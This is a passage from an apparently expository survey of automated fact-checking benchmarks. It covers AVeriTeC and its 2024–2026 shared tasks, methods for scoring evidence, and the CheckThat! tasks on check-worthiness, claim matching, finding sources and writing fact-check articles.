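This procedure tests whether the recorded answers are enough to lead someone new to the claim to the same verdict. It improves on MultiFC, whose search results may not settle the claim at all, but it doesn't test whether the answers are complete. For Griffith's claim, the evidence ends with a preliminary estimate for 2018, although the claim dates from late 2020, and the last answer switches from all greenhouse gases to carbon dioxide. Someone could reasonably argue that a fall of 12% over ten years outweighs a rise of 3.4% in one and label the claim "supported", but a system that did so would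 be marked wrong.

To measure how often people would disagree like this, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators write fresh questions and answers for 100 claims and choose a verdict. They report a kappa of 0.62, using a version that assumes four equally likely verdicts and therefore a 25% chance of agreeing by luck. That figure implies that the two groups agreed on about 71% of the claims. The more common version of kappa accounts for the fact that most of the claims are refuted, which makes lucky agreement more likely, and gives 0.50. The same version gave 0.68 for FEVER. Some loss of agreement is expected when annotators can choose evidence from the whole web instead of the opening sections of Wikipedia pages.

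The finished dataset had 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, all in English. The researchers split it by date, with training claims up to August 2020 and test claims from November 2020 to December 2021. For the 2024 shared task, they processed another 2,000 articles in the same way and added 1,215 test claims, which brought the total to 5,783 and extended the period to August 2023. Splitting by date stops a system from learning about a test claim through evidence for a later training claim. It was also meant to keep text about the test claims out of language models' training data, but it no longer does, since current models were trained on text published long after 2023.

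AVeriTeC is small because annotating claims with questions and answers is slow. WatClaimCheck has about six times as many claims. But AVeriTeC's questions and answers let organisers score a system's evidence as well as its verdict, which is why the recent FEVER workshops have used AVeriTeC and its successor for their shared tasks.

### Images and other languages

AVeriTeC excluded claims that depend on images, which are a large part of what fact-checkers deal with. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, cite an estimate that about 80% of online claims involve images or other media. Their dataset, AVerImaTeC, has 1,297 claims that combine text with at least one image. The annotators followed much the same procedure as for AVeriTeC, with self-contained claims, questions and answers, evidence older than the claim, and a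 justification for the verdict.

The main difference is how the fact-checkers investigated the claims. For half of the training claims and two thirds of the test claims, they used reverse image search, which finds web pages where a given picture has appeared. This can reveal, for example, that a photograph is older than the event it supposedly shows. The evidence from such a search is usually text about the picture, and only 1.6% of the annotators' answers are images.

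Cao and colleagues also excluded fact-checking sites from the collection of web documents they gave participants. The collection for the 2024 AVeriTeC task had accidentally included fact-checks of some test claims. AVerImaTeC has only 352 test claims, though, which is too few to separate systems whose scores are close.

English dominates datasets with images even more than the number of countries with fact-checkers would suggest. In *An In-Depth Survey on Multimodal Automatic Fact-Checking Datasets*, Gallegos Carvajal, Portelli and colleagues (2026) examined 39 datasets that combine text with images or video. They found that 33 include English and only five cover more than one language. Only 13 supply evidence, and most of those take it from fact-checking sites. The researchers began the survey because, while building their own system, they found missing image files and evidence that gave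 away the verdict.

The French and German dataset helps with the shortage of languages but has the same problem with evidence. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues used language models to extract evidence from the fact-check articles and sort it into six types, such as expert testimony, official records and eyewitness accounts. The dataset is useful for studying how fact-checkers in different countries argue, or for training a system to write justifications. It is a poor test of whether a system can check a new claim, because it contains only the evidence that the fact-checker found and chose to include.

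### The claims that archives leave out

All of these datasets inherit the fact-checkers' choice of claims. This has the benefit that a professional considered every claim worth checking. But fact-checkers prefer claims that look false, so the datasets contain few of the ordinary, accurate statements that make up much of public speech. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues built AVeriTeC, they included every claim from their period that ClaimReview listed with a "true" or similar rating, but only about a quarter of the claims in the dataset are supported.

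The effect varies between organisations. In the French data, about a quarter of the claims checked by the broadcaster TF1 are true, compared with fewer than one in 200 of those checked by the news agency AFP. The gap reflects which claims each newsroom selects, and a system trained on both could learn to associate AFP's usual subjects with falsehood.

Archives also leave out the checks that fact-checkers could not finish. If a ministry never replies or the figures don't exist, a fact-checker may drop the claim and publish nothing. Those claims would be the most natural examples of "not enough evidence". In AVeriTeC, most claims with this label do have a published fact-check, but the annotators could not settle them with what they found online. A journalist may be able to check some of them by telephone. A system's score on this label is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise when a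 new claim can't be settled.

AVeriTeC filters published claims further, excluding predictions and claims on which two pairs of annotators disagreed. Discarding the disputed claims makes the gold verdicts more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than newsroom fact-checking, because arguable claims are the ones for which PolitiFact needs three editors.

Funding also affects which claims get checked. According to Ryan's 2025 census, about a third of the world's active fact-checking projects were in a Meta programme early that year that paid them to check posts on its platforms. The posts circulating on Facebook and Instagram therefore probably influenced which claims entered the archives. Meta has since ended the programme in the United States, and in an April 2026 survey summarised on Poynter's *International Fact Checking Day* page, fact-checking organisations reported more layoffs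 and narrower coverage. A dataset built from the fact-checks of 2026 may contain a different mix of claims from one built in 2023, even if the claims people make in public have not changed.

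## How do the AVeriTeC campaigns score evidence and verdicts together?

AVeriTeC's gold evidence is a set of questions and answers in the annotators' own words. No system will reproduce that text exactly, so a program has to estimate whether a system's evidence is close enough. In FEVER, the evidence consists of Wikipedia sentences, so a program can look up whether the ones a system chose are in the gold evidence.

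The AVeriTeC campaigns keep FEVER's rule that a correct verdict earns a point only if it comes with adequate evidence. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims that earn the point. The FEVER workshop has hosted three of these campaigns, two with text claims in 2024 and 2025 and one with image-text claims in 2026. The organisers changed the test for adequate evidence each time.

### The knowledge store

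The original AVeriTeC baseline searched the web through a paid Google service, which was too expensive for many research groups. For the 2024 campaign, Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore released a knowledge store, a fixed collection of web documents for each claim. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write search queries from the claim and its gold questions and answers, and kept the first page of Google results for each query, limited to pages older than the claim. They added the documents the annotators had used, along with distractors, which they found by changing the names, dates or events in the queries. The average claim had 955 documents. Teams could use the store, their own searches or both.

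The store saves money and lets everyone search the same material, but it also makes the search easier than a fact-checker's. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, compared how often different queries found complete evidence for 20 claims:

| Search queries | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim itself | 6 of 20 |
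| Questions written by a language model | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by the annotators | 16 of 20 |
| All the queries used to build the store | 19 of 20 |

The annotators wrote their questions with the published fact-check in front of them, so a system checking a new claim has only the first two options. Newer language models may well write better questions than the older ones in this comparison. But the store also includes the gold documents, so a system that uses it is searching a collection that already contains the answer.

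The store lacks some of the evidence it should contain. The program that copied text from the web pages often failed, and many documents in the store were empty. A team called Papelo found that at least one gold document had not been copied properly for 297 of the 500 validation claims. Papelo used live Google searches instead and came fifth out of 21 in 2024, so a team could compete without the store.

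### Scoring by word overlap in 2024

Most teams in 2024 submitted their evidence as question-answer pairs, like the gold evidence. The scoring program compared each submitted pair with each gold pair using METEOR, a measure of word overlap that researchers originally developed for machine translation. It then matched submitted pairs with gold pairs, one to one, in whatever way gave the highest total. The procedure for finding the best matching is called the Hungarian algorithm, so the measure is known as Hungarian METEOR:

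evidence score = (1 / |G|) × max over M of Σ f(s, g)

G is the set of gold pairs and |G| is their number. M is a possible one-to-one matching, and the sum adds the METEOR overlap f(s, g) between each submitted pair s and the gold pair g that M matches to it. The program ignored any submitted pairs after the tenth.

A system earned the point for a correct verdict only if its evidence score was at least 0.25.

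Morgan Griffith's claim about US greenhouse emissions has three gold pairs, which give the total for 2007, the total for 2017 and the rise in 2018. Suppose a system submits two pairs with these overlaps (the numbers are invented):

| | Gold pair 1 (2007) | Gold pair 2 (2017) | Gold pair 3 (2018 rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First submitted pair | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second submitted pair | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

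The best matching assigns the first submitted pair to gold pair 1 and the second to gold pair 2. Gold pair 3 has no match and counts as zero, so the evidence score is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0) / 3, or 0.30. This score passes, so the system earns the point if its verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

If the system submits only the first pair, its evidence score is 0.5 / 3, or 0.17, and it fails even with the right verdict. If it submits both pairs and a copy of the first, the copy can match gold pair 3, and the score rises to (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.37.

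Copying a question adds no information, so it should not raise the score. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues added two copies of every question to their baseline's evidence, its evidence score rose by two points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point. These gains were small, but submitting too few question-answer pairs made it hard to pass. A system that submitted one pair for a claim with three gold pairs needed an overlap of 0.75. The top three teams submitted between nine and ten pairs per claim on average, and the bottom two submitted one.

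In the example, the system passed with 0.30 even though it found nothing about the 2018 rise, the reason the claim is not simply "supported". Averaging over gold pairs gives each pair equal weight, but a fact-checker would base the verdict on the 2018 figure.

### The 2024 results

The 2024 test had 2,215 claims. Eighteen of the 21 teams beat the baseline, which scored 11% using the older language models BLOOM and BERT. TUDA_MAI won with 63%, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. HUMANE, a team led from Soongsil University in Seoul, came second with 57%, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B. AIC CTU, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, came third with 50%, also using GPT-4o.

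A system that answered "refuted" for every test claim would have got about 64% of verdicts right, slightly above the winner's AVeriTeC score, but without evidence it would have scored zero. The evidence requirement also affects the order of the teams. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports verdict accuracy alone on the 500 validation claims, where the runner-up's system beats the winner's by 75.2% to 72.4%. The AVeriTeC scores come from the test set, which has different claims, so they can't be compared directly with these accuracies.

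The score does not measure whether the page a system cites contains its answer. The organisers checked this separately for the top four teams, first automatically and then by reading 20 answers per team that the automatic check had not confirmed. All of TUDA_MAI's answers were taken directly from their sources. The cited documents supported 19 of the 20 answers from HUMANE and 17 from AIC CTU, but only 12 from the fourth-placed team, Dunamu-ml. The overall rates are probably higher, since these samples left out the answers that the automatic check had confirmed. Still, a fact-checker would have to open every link, and could stop trusting a system because of unsupported answers even if they didn't lower its score.

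### What people thought of the evidence

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also asked the teams to rate one another's evidence. Raters scored each sample from 1 to 5 on coverage of the gold evidence, relevance to the claim, coherence, consistency and repetition. After the organisers removed unusable samples and those they had included to test the raters, 278 remained.

The word-overlap score had almost no relationship with these ratings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the samples and 0 means no relationship, the correlation was 0.005 for coverage and 0.008 for relevance. The highest was 0.12, for repetition.

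Two examples show how poor evidence could score highly. For a claim that new changes to Britain's Highway Code told drivers to leave five feet when overtaking cyclists, one system submitted two relevant questions and answered both with "No answer could be found". Its evidence was still among the highest-scoring, probably because the questions shared many words with the gold ones. Another claim gave the salary of a newly qualified teacher as £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018, but the gold evidence gives £23,720 for 2018. A system that simply returned the claim's own figures scored highly because one wrong number makes little difference to word overlap. The human rater also gave that evidence full marks for coverage, so the human ratings are imperfect too.

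The organisers say the ratings nevertheless put the teams in a similar order to the leaderboard. Their published average coverage marks only partly support this. TUDA_MAI and AIC CTU share the top mark of 4.1, but second-placed HUMANE has 2.8, below the 3.3 of the team that finished last. With about 13 samples per team, some of this mismatch is chance. The organisers had also discarded evidence that was empty or completely irrelevant, which probably raised the weaker systems' marks.

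### A language model as judge

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, proposed having a language model compare the evidence instead. The model splits the gold evidence and the submitted evidence into separate facts. It then decides whether each fact in one set has support in the other, using only the two texts and no outside knowledge. This gives two scores:

precision = submitted facts that the gold evidence supports / all submitted facts

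recall = gold facts that the submitted evidence supports / all gold facts

The campaigns use only recall, so that systems do not lose points for adding useful background. If the model counts one fact per gold answer for Griffith's claim, a system that reports the totals for 2007 and 2017 has a recall of 2/3. Repeating either total does not raise recall, because each gold fact counts only once.

Ev2R also has a second component, which the campaigns left out. A smaller language model uses the claim and the submitted evidence to estimate the probability of the gold verdict. The full Ev2R score is the average of this probability and the F1 of precision and recall. The second component gives some credit to evidence that differs from the gold evidence but supports the same verdict.

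The researchers first validated the method on the 278 samples from 2024. For coverage, the correlation between recall and the human ratings was 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, 0.34 with GPT-4o, 0.30 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.13 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. All four exceed Hungarian METEOR's 0.005, but the correlation varies considerably with the judge. Ordinary METEOR, which doesn't use one-to-one matching, reached 0.23. This suggests that the matching, and not just the reliance on shared words, caused much of Hungarian METEOR's poor correlation in 2024.

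They then altered the evidence in ways that should or should not affect its score. With GPT-4o as judge, recall changed as follows:

| Change to the evidence | Should the score fall? | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a substantial part | Yes | −59.5% |
| Shuffle all the words | Yes | −6.0% |
| Repeat sentences | No | −0.1% |
| Add an unrelated sentence | No | −2.2% |
| Replace words with synonyms | No | −11.3% |

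Recall mostly changed as it should, although synonyms lowered it more than they should have. Shuffling the words lowered it by only 6%, even though a person could not have followed the result. The model could apparently still identify the facts. High recall therefore does not mean that a reader could use the evidence, although no serious team would submit shuffled text.

### Open models and a time limit in 2025

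The second campaign used 1,000 new claims from 2024 and had stricter rules. Systems could use only open models, which anyone can download, and had to run on a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory. They had to work from the knowledge store and take no more than a minute per claim on average. The main reasons Akhtar, Aly and colleagues gave were that results become impossible to reproduce when a company changes the model behind them, and that fact-checking organisations often cannot afford expensive tools.

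Teams submitted their software and the organisers ran it. One of the eight systems never worked, and the other seven needed some manual repairs before they would run. The minute per claim did not include collecting the web documents, and a system could finish one stage for all 1,000 claims before starting the next. A journalist checking a single new claim would therefore need more than the reported time, at least to gather the documents.

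AIC CTU won with a score of 0.33 and took 54 seconds per claim. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes a simple system that divides the stored documents into passages and finds the 40 closest in meaning to the claim. From these it selects 10 that are relevant but different from one another, and adds the surrounding text. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 then reads up to 60,000 characters (about 33 pages) and writes the questions, answers and verdict in one step. Ullrich and Drchal attribute their success mainly to giving the model long passages, where the baseline used single sentences.

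HUMANE came second with 0.27. The baseline, a smaller and faster version of HUMANE's 2024 system, scored 0.20. Six teams beat the baseline, two of them by negligible margins.

For this campaign the organisers replaced Hungarian METEOR with Ev2R recall and raised the threshold to 0.5. They chose that value by looking at 100 claims for which two sets of annotators had collected evidence independently. Ullrich and Drchal published the new scores next to those that the same systems would have received under the old method:

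| System | New score (Ev2R) | Old score (Hungarian METEOR) |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| HUMANE | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| FZIGOT | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| EFC | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Checkmate | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The claims and verdicts are the same in both columns, and only the test for adequate evidence differs. EFC came fifth, but under the old method it would have led the teams in the table. AIC CTU would have been fourth, and the baseline would have beaten them all. Ullrich and Drchal write that their win surprised them, since neither the old score nor the rankings during development had suggested they would win.

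Human raters mostly agreed with the new method. They rated 198 samples, and AIC CTU's evidence had the highest average coverage rating, 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for EFC's. Across all the samples, the automatic evidence score had a correlation of 0.40 with the coverage ratings and 0.24 with the relevance ratings. These correlations are much higher than in 2024, but the score would still often misjudge individual claims.

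Under the new method, systems also scored lower on numerical claims than on claims about events and properties. AIC CTU earned the point for 17% of the former and 40% of the latter, and the other teams showed a similar gap. The gap had been much smaller in 2024, and Akhtar, Aly and colleagues think that the change of method probably contributed. A wrong salary or budget total barely affects word overlap, but a judge that compares facts should reject it. If so, the 2024 scores understated how weak the systems were on numerical claims, such as the one Mitch Daniels made about the debt.

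The hardware limits probably held the systems back, but it is unclear by how much. When the organisers replaced Qwen3 in the winning system with GPT-4o, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.27. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it was 0.32. The organisers had not adapted the system to either model, so these scores are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o could have done, and all of these models are now old.

### Images in 2026

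The 2026 campaign used the 352 image-text test claims of AVerImaTeC. Cao and colleagues lifted the restrictions, so teams could again use commercial models and their own searches. They kept Ev2R recall but set its threshold at 0.3 and this time used the open model Gemma 3 27B as judge. If a piece of gold evidence includes an image, the judge first compares the text and then rates the similarity of the images from 0 to 10. A rating below 8 does not count as a match.

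Fourteen teams took part during development and six entered the final test:

| System | Main model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5455 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.5369 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.3466 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.2557 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.2358 |
| fv | Not described | 0.1591 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.1136 |

HUMANE's lead over ADA-AGGR amounts to three claims. The top three all used large commercial models, but the model alone does not explain the order. HUMANE also collected the knowledge store's documents again with better software, which gave it 24% more text about the claims. AIC CTU aimed for a system that was cheap and easy to copy. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) reports that the system needed one language model request per claim and one reverse image search per picture.

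Judging evidence was harder with images. In another round of ratings by the teams, the correlation between two human raters was 0.50 for coverage. The correlation between the automatic score and the raters was 0.31 overall and 0.06 for evidence from HUMANE, the winner, so the automatic score was almost no help in telling which of HUMANE's samples were better. HUMANE had submitted only text, which the raters often thought was enough, but some of the gold evidence included the image from the claim. The raters still gave HUMANE the highest average mark, so its first place looks reasonable even though the automatic scoring of its individual claims does not.

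A better judge could probably match the human raters more closely. But the raters agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how accurate any automatic score can be shown to be.

### Comparing the three years

HUMANE scored 57% in 2024, 27% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Its technology did not collapse and then recover. Almost everything about the test had changed:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
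| Test claims | 2,215, text | 1,000, text | 352, text and images |
| Share refuted | About 64% | 72% | 78% |
| Evidence measure | Hungarian METEOR | Ev2R recall | Ev2R recall with image comparison |
| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Models | Any | Open, on one 23 GB processor | Any |
| Evidence source | Store or own search | Store only | Store or own search |
| Baseline | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Winner | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

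The thresholds are not on a common scale, because 0.25 applies to shared words and 0.5 to recovered facts, so 0.5 isn't simply twice as strict. The 2025 and 2026 thresholds are closer in meaning, but a system that finds one of three gold facts fails at the 2025 threshold of 0.5 and passes at the 2026 threshold of 0.3.

The winners' margins over their baselines can't be compared between 2024 and 2025 because the baselines were different systems. The 2025 baseline was a cut-down version of the 2024 runner-up, so it was much harder to beat than the 2024 baseline.

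Even the same system can get quite different scores within a year. Ullrich and Drchal's system scored 0.42 on the validation claims, with Llama 3.3 70B as judge, and 0.33 on the 2025 test. The scores are useful for comparing systems in the same campaign if the difference amounts to more than a few claims. Measuring progress since 2024 would require running old and new systems on the same claims with the same judge.

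### Good evidence that is not the gold evidence

All three campaigns score evidence by how closely it matches what one group of annotators found. Ev2R can match the same fact in different words, but it gives no credit for a different fact, even one that settles the claim equally well. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues give an example about alcohol consumption in South Africa. One person might report that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries, and another that the average person drank 7.1 litres. Either fact could help compare South Africa with other countries, but neither includes the other.

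The same could easily happen with the Daniels claim. If the gold evidence contained only the White House figures, a system that cited the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts could get no point despite having an authoritative source and the right verdict.

The 2025 ratings suggest that this is common. Raters gave 79% of the samples one of the top two marks for relevance and 41% one of the bottom two for coverage, so at least a fifth were relevant to the claim but contained little or none of the gold evidence. Some of these would not have been enough to settle the claim, but others probably were.

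The knowledge store adds to the problem because the organisers built it largely from the gold questions. It has plenty of documents for the annotators' line of reasoning but may have few for others. Teams with their own search engines found it easier to explore alternatives, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge, but the scoring gave them little reason to do so.

A more capable language model would not fix this, since the judge is instructed to compare the evidence with the gold answers. Adding the second half of Ev2R might help. On the 2024 samples, its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with whether people reached the same verdict from the submitted evidence as from the gold evidence, compared with 0.31 for recall with GPT-4o. But models of this kind can pick the right verdict from superficial cues in the wording.

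Sticking to the gold evidence can also be justified, because different evidence is sometimes worse. Two examples from Akhtar and colleagues' paper on Ev2R show how hard it is to tell when it is. The first claim is that Nigeria receives the fifth-largest amount of money from its citizens abroad. The gold evidence puts the country seventh and a system's evidence puts it sixth, so both refute the claim. The second claim is that Scotland spends more on health per head than the rest of the UK. The gold evidence puts Scotland behind Wales and Northern Ireland, while a system found figures for 2013/14 that put Scotland first. Both systems would lose recall because their numbers don't match the gold evidence. An editor would probably accept the first system's evidence and ask the second for more recent figures.

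## How are claim selection, claim matching and article writing tested?

AVeriTeC starts with an already chosen claim and stops at the verdict. CheckThat! has offered tasks for most steps of the newsroom process. It has run every year since 2018 at CLEF, a European conference where researchers compare search and language systems.

### Choosing claims

ClaimBuster, a system from the University of Texas at Arlington, was ranking claims before CheckThat! existed. Its developers took sentences from televised US presidential debates and asked people, many of them students, whether the public would want to know if each sentence was true. The labelers could answer that a sentence contained no factual claim, an unimportant one or an important one, such as "He voted against the first Gulf War." The published dataset has 23,533 sentences from debates between 1960 and 2016.

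A classifier trained on these labels gives every new sentence a score from 0 to 1, so a fact-checker can start with the highest-scoring sentences. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, compared the scores with what professionals chose to check in the primary debates before the 2016 election. Sentences that PolitiFact checked averaged about 0.44, and the rest averaged about 0.26. The crowd's idea of importance is therefore related to the editors', but the scores of the two groups probably overlap a good deal.

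In the first CheckThat! campaigns, in 2018 and 2019, the organisers labelled a debate sentence check-worthy if FactCheck.org's editors had chosen to check it. Systems had to rank all the sentences in a debate, and the organisers scored each ranking by average precision, which is the mean of the precision at the position of each check-worthy sentence. If a system ranks five sentences and the two check-worthy ones come first and fourth, the precision at those positions is 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If they come second and third, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.58.

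The best system averaged only 0.13 across the test debates in 2018 and 0.17 in 2019. In 2020, the organisers added English tweets about COVID-19 and had annotators judge whether each tweet contained a verifiable claim, looked false, would interest the public, could do harm, and should be verified by a professional fact-checker. The best score on the tweets was 0.81.

Most of that jump comes from differences in the data rather than better systems. A random ranking gets an average precision roughly equal to the share of items that are check-worthy, which was 2–3% for the debate sentences and over 40% for the test tweets. The labels also differ. Annotators label tweets using the same text the system sees, while FactCheck.org's choices of debate sentences depend on things that are not in the transcript.

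Mitch Daniels's claim about interest on the debt is clearly factual and important, but an editor would also consider his possible run for president, how many people had heard the speech, and whether a reporter who understood budgets was free that week. A rumour about a poisonous home remedy could take priority because people might act on it the same day. A month later, neither might be worth checking. Two newsrooms with different staff can reasonably choose different claims from the same speech, but the dataset records one choice and marks all others as wrong.

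FactCheck.org also drops claims that turn out to be accurate, so a sentence that its staff thought worth investigating can end up labelled as not check-worthy. No system could predict that label without checking the claim first. Low scores on the early debates were therefore partly due to the labels, although the systems were also weak by later standards.

Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, a group of Full Fact staff and academics, proposed a way around this in *Toward Automated Factchecking*. They dropped importance from the labels and had annotators mark only whether a sentence contained a checkable claim, and of what type. They reasoned that people label checkable claims more consistently because importance varies with the person, the place and the moment. Editors then have to choose which claims matter from a longer list.

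CheckThat! later replaced the ranking with a yes-or-no decision, scored by F1 for the check-worthy class. In 2024, the best system on English political debates was a version of Llama 2 with an F1 of 0.80. That is a good result for a 2023 model, and newer models may do better. But the score only measures how well the yes-or-no labels agree with those of annotators, and a newsroom with time to check three claims a day needs a ranking to choose them.

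### Finding an earlier fact-check

In claim matching, a system receives a post and a collection of published fact-checks, and ranks the fact-checks by how likely they are to match the post. Struß and colleagues put this step directly after check-worthiness in their pipeline because people keep rewording and reposting claims that fact-checkers have already shown to be false.

The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank. For each post, the scorer divides 1 by the position of the right fact-check, gives 0 if it does not appear in the part of the list that counts, and averages over the N posts:

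MRR = (1 / N) × Σ (1 / position of the right fact-check)

Suppose three people post the same rumour and only the top five results count:

| Post | Position of the right fact-check | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the rumour almost word for word | 1 | 1 |
| Rewords it | 4 | 0.25 |
| Translates it | Not in the top five | 0 |

The mean reciprocal rank is 1.25 / 3, or 0.42. Another common measure, success at five, is the share of posts whose fact-check appears in the top five, here two out of three. If the system moved the second post's fact-check from fourth place to first, the mean reciprocal rank would rise to 0.67 and success at five would stay the same. Success at five matters more to a journalist who will look through a short list, while a system that attaches fact-checks to posts automatically must rank the right one first.

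By 2020, systems were good at matching English tweets to claims that had already been checked. That year's CheckThat! task used tweets that the fact-checking site Snopes had cited in its articles, and about 10,000 claims that Snopes had checked. The winning system, based on RoBERTa, scored 0.93 on a measure that equals the mean reciprocal rank when each tweet has one right answer.

Rumours also cross languages, and SemEval-2025 Task 7, part of a yearly series of language-processing competitions, tested whether systems could match social media posts with fact-checks in many languages. It drew on MultiClaim, a dataset that Pikuliak and colleagues published in 2023 with about 28,000 posts in 27 languages and 206,000 fact-checks in 39. The posts and fact-checks were paired using links that fact-checkers had made between them. In one part of the competition, the post and the fact-check were in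 the same language, and the test included Polish and Turkish, for which the teams had received no training data. In the other part, the post and the fact-check could be in different languages.

The organisers measured success at ten, the share of queries with a correct match among the top ten results. The best score was about 96% when the languages were the same and about 86% when they could differ. Strong teams typically used a multilingual embedding model to find candidates, then a language model to reorder them.

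These are high scores for a task that fact-checkers do every day, and they are easier to believe than high scores for verdicts because a person can confirm a match in seconds. But every test post has a matching fact-check, whereas in a newsroom often nobody has checked the claim yet, and success at ten does not measure whether a system recognises this. Only recorded links count, so a system that finds another organisation's check of the same rumour may get no credit. Matches are also labelled only yes or no, so the labels cannot show that an earlier check is useful when its verdict does not apply to the new claim, as with PolitiFact's check of Rand Paul for someone checking Daniels.

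### Finding the study behind a post

One of the three tasks in the 2026 edition of CheckThat! applied the same kind of search to science. People on social media often make claims like "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work" without a link. A fact-checker needs to find the study to judge whether it is any good and whether the post describes it correctly. The organisers gave systems posts from X in English, German and French that mentioned a paper without linking to it, and the systems had to search a pool of 10,000 scientific papers for the right one. The organisers scored the results by mean reciprocal rank within the top five.

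Claim2Source came first of the 37 teams, with an average score of 0.763 across the three languages. The next two scores were 0.758 and 0.746, according to *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026*, a paper by another participating team. Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*. GritLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, reduces the pool to 100 papers. A version of Qwen3 then reorders them, and Kimi K2.6, a much larger language model, picks one of the top ten. In the team's development tests, the average score was 0.64 after the first stage, 0.74 after the second and 0.76 after the third.

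Language models clearly improved the matching of posts to papers. In *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026*, Rashid, Baniya and colleagues (2026) report that matching words alone scored 0.50 on the English test posts and ranked the right paper first for 45% of them. Their full system, in which Qwen2.5 14B rates 50 candidate papers for each post, scored 0.64 and ranked the right paper first for 58%. Claim2Source scored 0.78 on the same posts.

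Kimi's instructions are to choose the paper that best matches the post and to consider whether the abstract is consistent with the post. Schreieder and colleagues describe this stage as finding the paper that best supports the claim. This is sensible when posts describe studies accurately, but if a post reverses a study's finding, the right paper contradicts the post, and a system that prefers supporting papers could pass over the one the fact-checker needs most. The overall score does not show how often this happens because it combines accurate and misleading posts. The pool also always contains the right paper, whereas a fact-checker has to search a far larger literature and sometimes finds that the study does not exist.

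### Choosing between lines of reasoning

Another task dealt with numerical claims, mostly taken from QuanTemp and from Arabic and Spanish data. In 2025, systems had to give a verdict on each claim, and 13 teams took part (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, the organisers also tested reasoning. They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 20 different explanations for each training claim, called "reasoning traces", each ending in a verdict. Systems had to rank the traces for a new claim and use the best ones to label it "true", "false" or "conflicting".

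CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* (2026) calculates the final score as the average of macro-F1 for the verdicts and recall at five for the ranking. Recall at five is the share of all good traces that the system ranks in its top five, and a trace counts as good if it leads to the gold verdict. These labels are easy to produce, but they don't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a poorly reasoned trace counts as good if its verdict happens to be correct.

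The label can have little to do with the reasoning, as an example on the task page shows. The claim concerns a photograph supposedly taken from the hacked account of a politician's son, and its label is "conflicting". Nine of the 15 traces end in "false" and six in "conflicting", but the reasoning in nearly all of them is that the claim can't be confirmed because the supplied evidence contains nothing about the photograph. The natural verdict would be "not enough evidence", but the dataset has no such label. A system therefore has to favour the six "conflicting" traces over the other nine, although a reader could hardly tell their reasoning apart.

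Recall at five also has a maximum below 1 when more than five traces reach the right verdict. If 15 of 20 traces do, even a perfect system can include only five of them, so its recall is 5/15, or 0.33. Easier claims have more such traces and therefore a lower maximum, which probably explains some of the low scores. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports a recall of 0.25 and a macro-F1 of 0.59 on the English test for its best system, which uses Qwen2.5-Math 7B. The average of the two is 0.42. A much simpler model based on word counts and matching numbers reached 0.41.

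In predicting verdicts, the Qwen system had an F1 of 0.89 for false claims but only 0.13 for conflicting ones, so it was nearly useless for the claims where a fact-checker would most want help. Its Arabic counterpart had a macro-F1 of 0.85, but the Arabic test contained no conflicting claims, so scores in the two languages cannot be compared.

### Writing the article

The last task of 2026 grew out of a study by Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026), who argued that research on automated fact-checking had neglected the article that readers see. Their system, QRAFT, uses two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in three roles: one gathers facts and proposes an outline, one writes, and one asks questions about the draft and revises it. QRAFT did better than several other systems on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers preferred human-written articles to QRAFT's, according to Truong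 and Tian (2026) in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*. The facts in QRAFT's articles were mostly relevant and came from the right sources, but the articles lacked an argument leading from the evidence to the verdict. Newer models may write better arguments.

Systems in the shared task received a claim, its speaker, the verdict and the documents that the original fact-checker had cited, and had to write a full article with links to its sources. The training data came from WatClaimCheck. Because the verdict and documents were provided, the task tested writing but not choosing evidence or reaching a verdict.

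Struß and colleagues planned three measures: entailment, citation correctness and citation completeness. The final rules, in CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* (2026), split correctness in two and average four scores:

- **Entailment** compares the generated article with the journalist's. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. The scorer cuts both articles into passages of three sentences, and a RoBERTa model estimates how strongly each passage in one article is connected in this way to its best match in the other. The scorer averages the results in both directions.
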